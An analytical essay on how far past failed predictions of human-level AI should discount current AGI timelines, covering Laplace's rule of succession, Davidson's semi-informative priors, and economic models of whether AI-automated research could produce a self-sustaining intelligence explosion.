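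The Institute's tournament will provide a somewhat better test in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.98 and 0.83, both close to the worst possible. If he hasn't, both groups will score almost perfectly, but that will be only weak evidence against AGI arriving in 2035.

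## What past errors imply for forecasts of the singularity

Many people dismiss current forecasts of human-level AI by pointing to the 1960s. Written out, their argument goes like this:

1. Leading AI experts of the 1960s confidently predicted human-level machines within a few decades, and they were wrong.
2. Today's experts resemble them in the ways that matter.
3. So people should discount today's dates, meaning that they should expect human-level AI later than the experts do.

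The argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases that serves as a guide to a new one. Armstrong and colleagues call this the outside view and cite evidence that it improves predictions in at least some fields. They also note that people rarely justify grouping particular cases together. Working on AI in both periods is not enough to make Simon's forecasts in 1960 a guide to those of a machine-learning researcher in 2026.

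### How confident the experts of the 1960s were

Simon, Minsky and Good fit the description, and John McCarthy probably does too. Muehlhauser quotes Hans Moravec's later claim that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Moravec thought this aim plausible at the time. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said the Dartmouth meeting had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

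Other experts were less sure. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He expected that to leave about 15 years in which people and computers would do their best work as partners, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Claude Shannon described a chart by his friend Edward Moore that arranged scientists by how far they thought computers resembled brains, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought machines were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the latter end. The chart would help show how opinion was spread, but nobody seems to know whether a copy survives.

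Most early AI papers gave no timeline. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, which would mean that the surviving forecasts come disproportionately from optimists. The 1972 survey partly corrects for this bias, and its respondents' typical error was much smaller than the famous quotations suggest. Past errors are therefore still a reason to discount current forecasts, but by less than those quotations alone would imply.

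### How similar today's experts are

The founders of AI had much less evidence than forecasters have in 2026. They extrapolated from programs that each did one small thing, such as playing checkers or answering questions about a single baseball season. A 1982 *Fortune* article called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", because people who had got a simple program to work thought they were already on the way to real intelligence. Forecasters in 2026 can look at single systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and can estimate a trend from years of test scores.

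This is a good reason to discount the forecasts less, but not to stop discounting them. The founders' evidence also looked strong at the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth predictions should, by every reasonable measure, have been much more reliable than those of an outsider like Hubert Dreyfus, but Dreyfus's proved more reliable. The founders had assumed that whatever is hard for people must be the hard part of intelligence. Forecasters in 2026 may be making an equally natural mistake, perhaps by assuming that a system that does well on difficult tests will soon do well at messy work.

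Both generations had reasons to promise a lot. In the same *Fortune* article, the AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, he and his colleagues found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". AI companies in 2026 need far more money than any laboratory of the 1960s did. But the incentive to exaggerate applies much more to company heads than to the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts' anonymous surveys.

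For a long time, researchers also had an incentive to avoid bold forecasts, which could damage their reputations. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on "the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". At a panel in 1984, when expert systems were making money, McDermott and other senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and introduced the term "AI winter" for what might follow. Muehlhauser's impression is that the failure of the early forecasts was well known and that researchers remembered it.

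If researchers have already moved their dates later because of the 1960s, a reader who moves them later again is correcting the same error twice. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. A reader who doubled their fifty years would have said 2116, but AI did it in about ten years, if proofs with human guidance count. Because the surveyed researchers have mostly predicted dates that were too late for language and mathematics, the history of AI forecasting no longer supports applying the same correction to all experts and all tasks. Readers still have good reason to move company heads' dates later, and to do the same with anyone's dates for household robots.

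Discounting a forecast also requires an estimate of how late it will be, because "later" could mean two years or two hundred. Simon and Newell's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as they had allowed. Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to automate all white-collar work by about the start of 2028, a little over a year after they wrote. If their forecast overruns by the same factor, the date moves to 2031. The researchers surveyed in 2024 allowed 18 years for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the same adjustment moves that date to 2096. So someone who fully accepts the discounting argument and applies even a large discount could still expect AI to be capable of all office work within five years. Four may also be the wrong factor for general intelligence, since Simon's forecast that machines would do "any work that a man can do"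 within twenty years is still unfulfilled after 66.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, a short post about technology predictions in general, Muehlhauser suggests discounting forecasts more selectively. His impression is that futurists have been fairly good at judging what is technically possible, too optimistic about when it will happen, and poor at predicting its effects on society. He also thinks educated opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become possible. In 1955, few prominent thinkers besides Turing, von Neumann and Good believed in human-level AI, and the proportion has grown ever since. Muehlhauser did not count predictions, and one reader replied that anyone who doesn't choose past predictions systematically will end up with those that were right or spectacularly wrong. If he is right, the failures of the 1960s are a reason to distrust predicted dates, but not a reason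 to think human-level AI is impossible.

### Starting from the failures alone

A reader who distrusts all experts could forecast from the single fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without agreed success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy.

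Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose that at the start every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Laplace's result is the same as if the observer had already seen two imaginary trials, one success and one failure. After *n* real failures, one of the *n* + 2 trials is a success. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of another failure is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. The chance that all of the next *m* years fail is

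(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of success within *m* years is whatever remains:

**m / (n + m + 1).**

In 1965, after nine years of failure, the rule gave a 10/(9 + 10 + 1), or 50%, chance of human-level AI within ten years. In 2026, after seventy years, it gives 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or about 12%.

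The figure for 1965 is a reason to doubt that the rule guards against hype. Good wrote that year that an ultraintelligent machine would "more probably than not" arrive by 2000, while the rule gave human-level AI a 78% chance by then. In 1972 the rule gave a 54% chance within twenty years, but only 27% of the surveyed computer scientists expected adult-level machines that soon. A person who relied only on the record would therefore have been more optimistic than most of the experts.

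Each year without success also moves the rule's median date two years later, so it recedes faster than the forecasters' dates in the old joke. The chance reaches 50% when *m* equals *n* + 1, so the median was 1975 in 1965 and is 2097 in 2026.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance (10/11) in the ten years after the Dartmouth meeting. These estimates are unrealistically high for such an ambitious research project. They also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Davidson points out that the 91% becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The rule's estimate for 2026 is a more plausible 12% only because seventy years of failure have lowered the unrealistic starting estimate.

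People who always predict failure may also owe their good record to luck. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great pandemic each year. One will come every fifty years on average, and until it does, forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. The same may be true of someone who has said "not this year" about human-level AI since 1956. Even if the true chance had been 2% every year, the probability of seventy years without success would have been 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%.

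### Davidson's amendment

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and the observer imagines one success in *N* earlier trials, the chance of success within *m* years after *n* failures becomes

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. Davidson prefers values of *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice.

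| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within ten years, from 1965 | Chance within ten years, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

With Davidson's central choice, 61 further years of failure lower the chance only from 3.1% to 2.6%, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from not getting it. This undermines the common claim that seventy years of failure make success in the next ten very unlikely. A low estimate has to come mostly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with. That belief may be right, but the failures since 1956 are weak evidence for it.

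Davidson chose his starting values by comparing AI with four other kinds of project and event. He lists 11 ambitious technical and scientific efforts, which took a median of 75 years to succeed. The list contains only successes, so it gives little support to a forecast of 2031, 75 years after Dartmouth. He tried to allow for the missing failures in his conservative estimate. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts they have much in common with AI. He calls all four comparisons weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

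A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for counting trials. Researchers in 1960 had machines with a few kilobytes of memory, so a decade of their work was a much smaller attempt than a decade of work now. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that many trials would occur by then. The founders' failures matter even less when trials are counted this way. After combining several versions of the calculation, he settled on 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

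Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point. It is an estimate for someone who has been isolated since 1956 and hears once a year how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson wrote in 2021 that leaving out this evidence made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, including it would probably raise the estimates.

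How much the AI systems of 2026 should change the estimate is a matter of judgement. Suppose someone starts with an 8% probability that AGI will arrive by 2036, and thinks systems this good are ten times as likely to exist if it will as if it won't. Her odds rise from 8:92 to 80:92, a probability of 47%. If she uses a ratio of three instead of ten, the probability is 21%. The history of failed forecasts helps her choose the starting 8% but not the ratio, and experts in 2026 disagree mostly about the ratio.

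### Whether an explosion would follow

Good predicted that human-level machines would arrive and that an intelligence explosion would follow, two claims that people often treat as one. He was cautious about the arrival, giving his 1962 date only "for what it is worth". But in both 1962 and 1965 he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He gave little argument for this beyond observing that a machine better than any engineer could design a better machine.

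Either claim could be true without the other. Human-level machines might improve only slowly, and AI could speed up its own development long before it can do a nurse's job, since designing AI takes only some human abilities.

Loose definitions make an intelligence explosion sound closer than it may be. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in AI thought the singularity was arriving, and defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. An AI that made AI research 1% faster would meet that definition, yet engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without this being called a singularity.

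*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion much more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is a mathematical ideal, and the paper mainly studies a milder event, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

A literal singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, requires very demanding conditions. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The waits of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But if training and testing mean that no generation can take less than a month, capability eventually doubles once a month. That would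 still transform the world, but capability would never become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards infinity requires the time per generation to approach zero rapidly, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which he thinks people have neglected.

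### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of computing. More capable AI does more of the research, and the research finds better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms goes round this loop and leads to more than 1% of further improvement, progress accelerates by itself. If it leads to less, the effect fades. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

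- **The return to research.** Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so they estimate this at 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each time effective computing power grows by a factor of about 2.7, the score rises by about 6.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

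For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the company would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

They then estimate what a point has been worth. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

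4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point, well below 15%. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

The estimate is an average, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 4^(1/8) − 1, or about 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody knows how the gain was distributed, but Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. Their result is fairly good evidence that AI was not accelerating itself through most of 2025, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

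The companies' own measurements show how much AI they now use in research. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and found that the model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

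These numbers are hard to interpret. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a good idea may take only ten lines. A share that grows a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the final share is large without knowing the starting one. People also tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far less than Anthropic's engineers had reported.

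METR's later finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence that AI helps, but it doesn't establish a self-sustaining acceleration either. A laboratory that works at double speed for ten years makes twenty years of progress, but an intelligence explosion would require its speed to keep rising without a growing supply of chips.

Naam's criticism concerns the least-measured part of the loop. If the real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are getting longer more slowly than the test tasks, a point on a capability index adds less to research than the tests suggest. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in "narrow" abilities, where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in software and mathematics, while improving much less at work that is hard to check. AI would then solve a series of long-standing mathematical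 problems while changing little in most offices. The events of autumn 2026 fit this scenario fairly well, though they also fit an early stage of broader acceleration.

Several obstacles could weaken the loop even if AI becomes an excellent researcher. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, so a thousand new AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some improvements also have a limit, such as a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed and so can become at most twice as fast.

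Experts disagree widely about how likely an acceleration is. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a system could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do.

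Clark also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper which argues that the possibility of fully automated AI research within a few years should be taken seriously. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A wish to attract investors is therefore a poor explanation for the paper as a whole. The authors' eminence is not a good reason to believe it either, since the field's founders were also eminent and their forecasts were wrong, as was Hinton's about radiologists. But the paper's main claim is easier to defend than Good's, because Good said an explosion was certain to follow, whereas a possibility can deserve preparation even at a probability of 10%.

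### Where the historical record helps

The failed forecasts of the 1960s were about when human-level machines would arrive. Good's claim about an intelligence explosion was conditional on their arrival, so nobody has been able to test it. His missed dates are a reason to trust his judgement less, but they are not evidence that an explosion won't follow if such machines are built.

The history of other technologies is more useful. Economists have studied research in industries from farming to semiconductors and found that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has needed increasing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same pattern when AI's own contribution to the research is excluded. If AI follows that pattern, Good was wrong to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, because each machine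 would be better at research but the next improvement would also be harder to find. Kurzweil's forecasts are a smaller warning, because he expected computing to grow at an ever-increasing rate and it did not.

The economist Robin Hanson treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to predict when the next will come and how fast it will be. Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. With less coal in Europe, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and a different climate could have changed the date of farming. Because the pattern depends on such accidents, it is a weak guide to when the next revolution will come.

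Past errors suggest that claims about how an intelligence explosion would change ordinary life deserve the most skepticism. Forecasters in 1964 could study existing computers and automatic machinery, and they still misjudged how these would affect jobs. Forecasters of life after an intelligence explosion have no such machines to study, and most of them also have to assume how governments, companies and voters would react within a few months.
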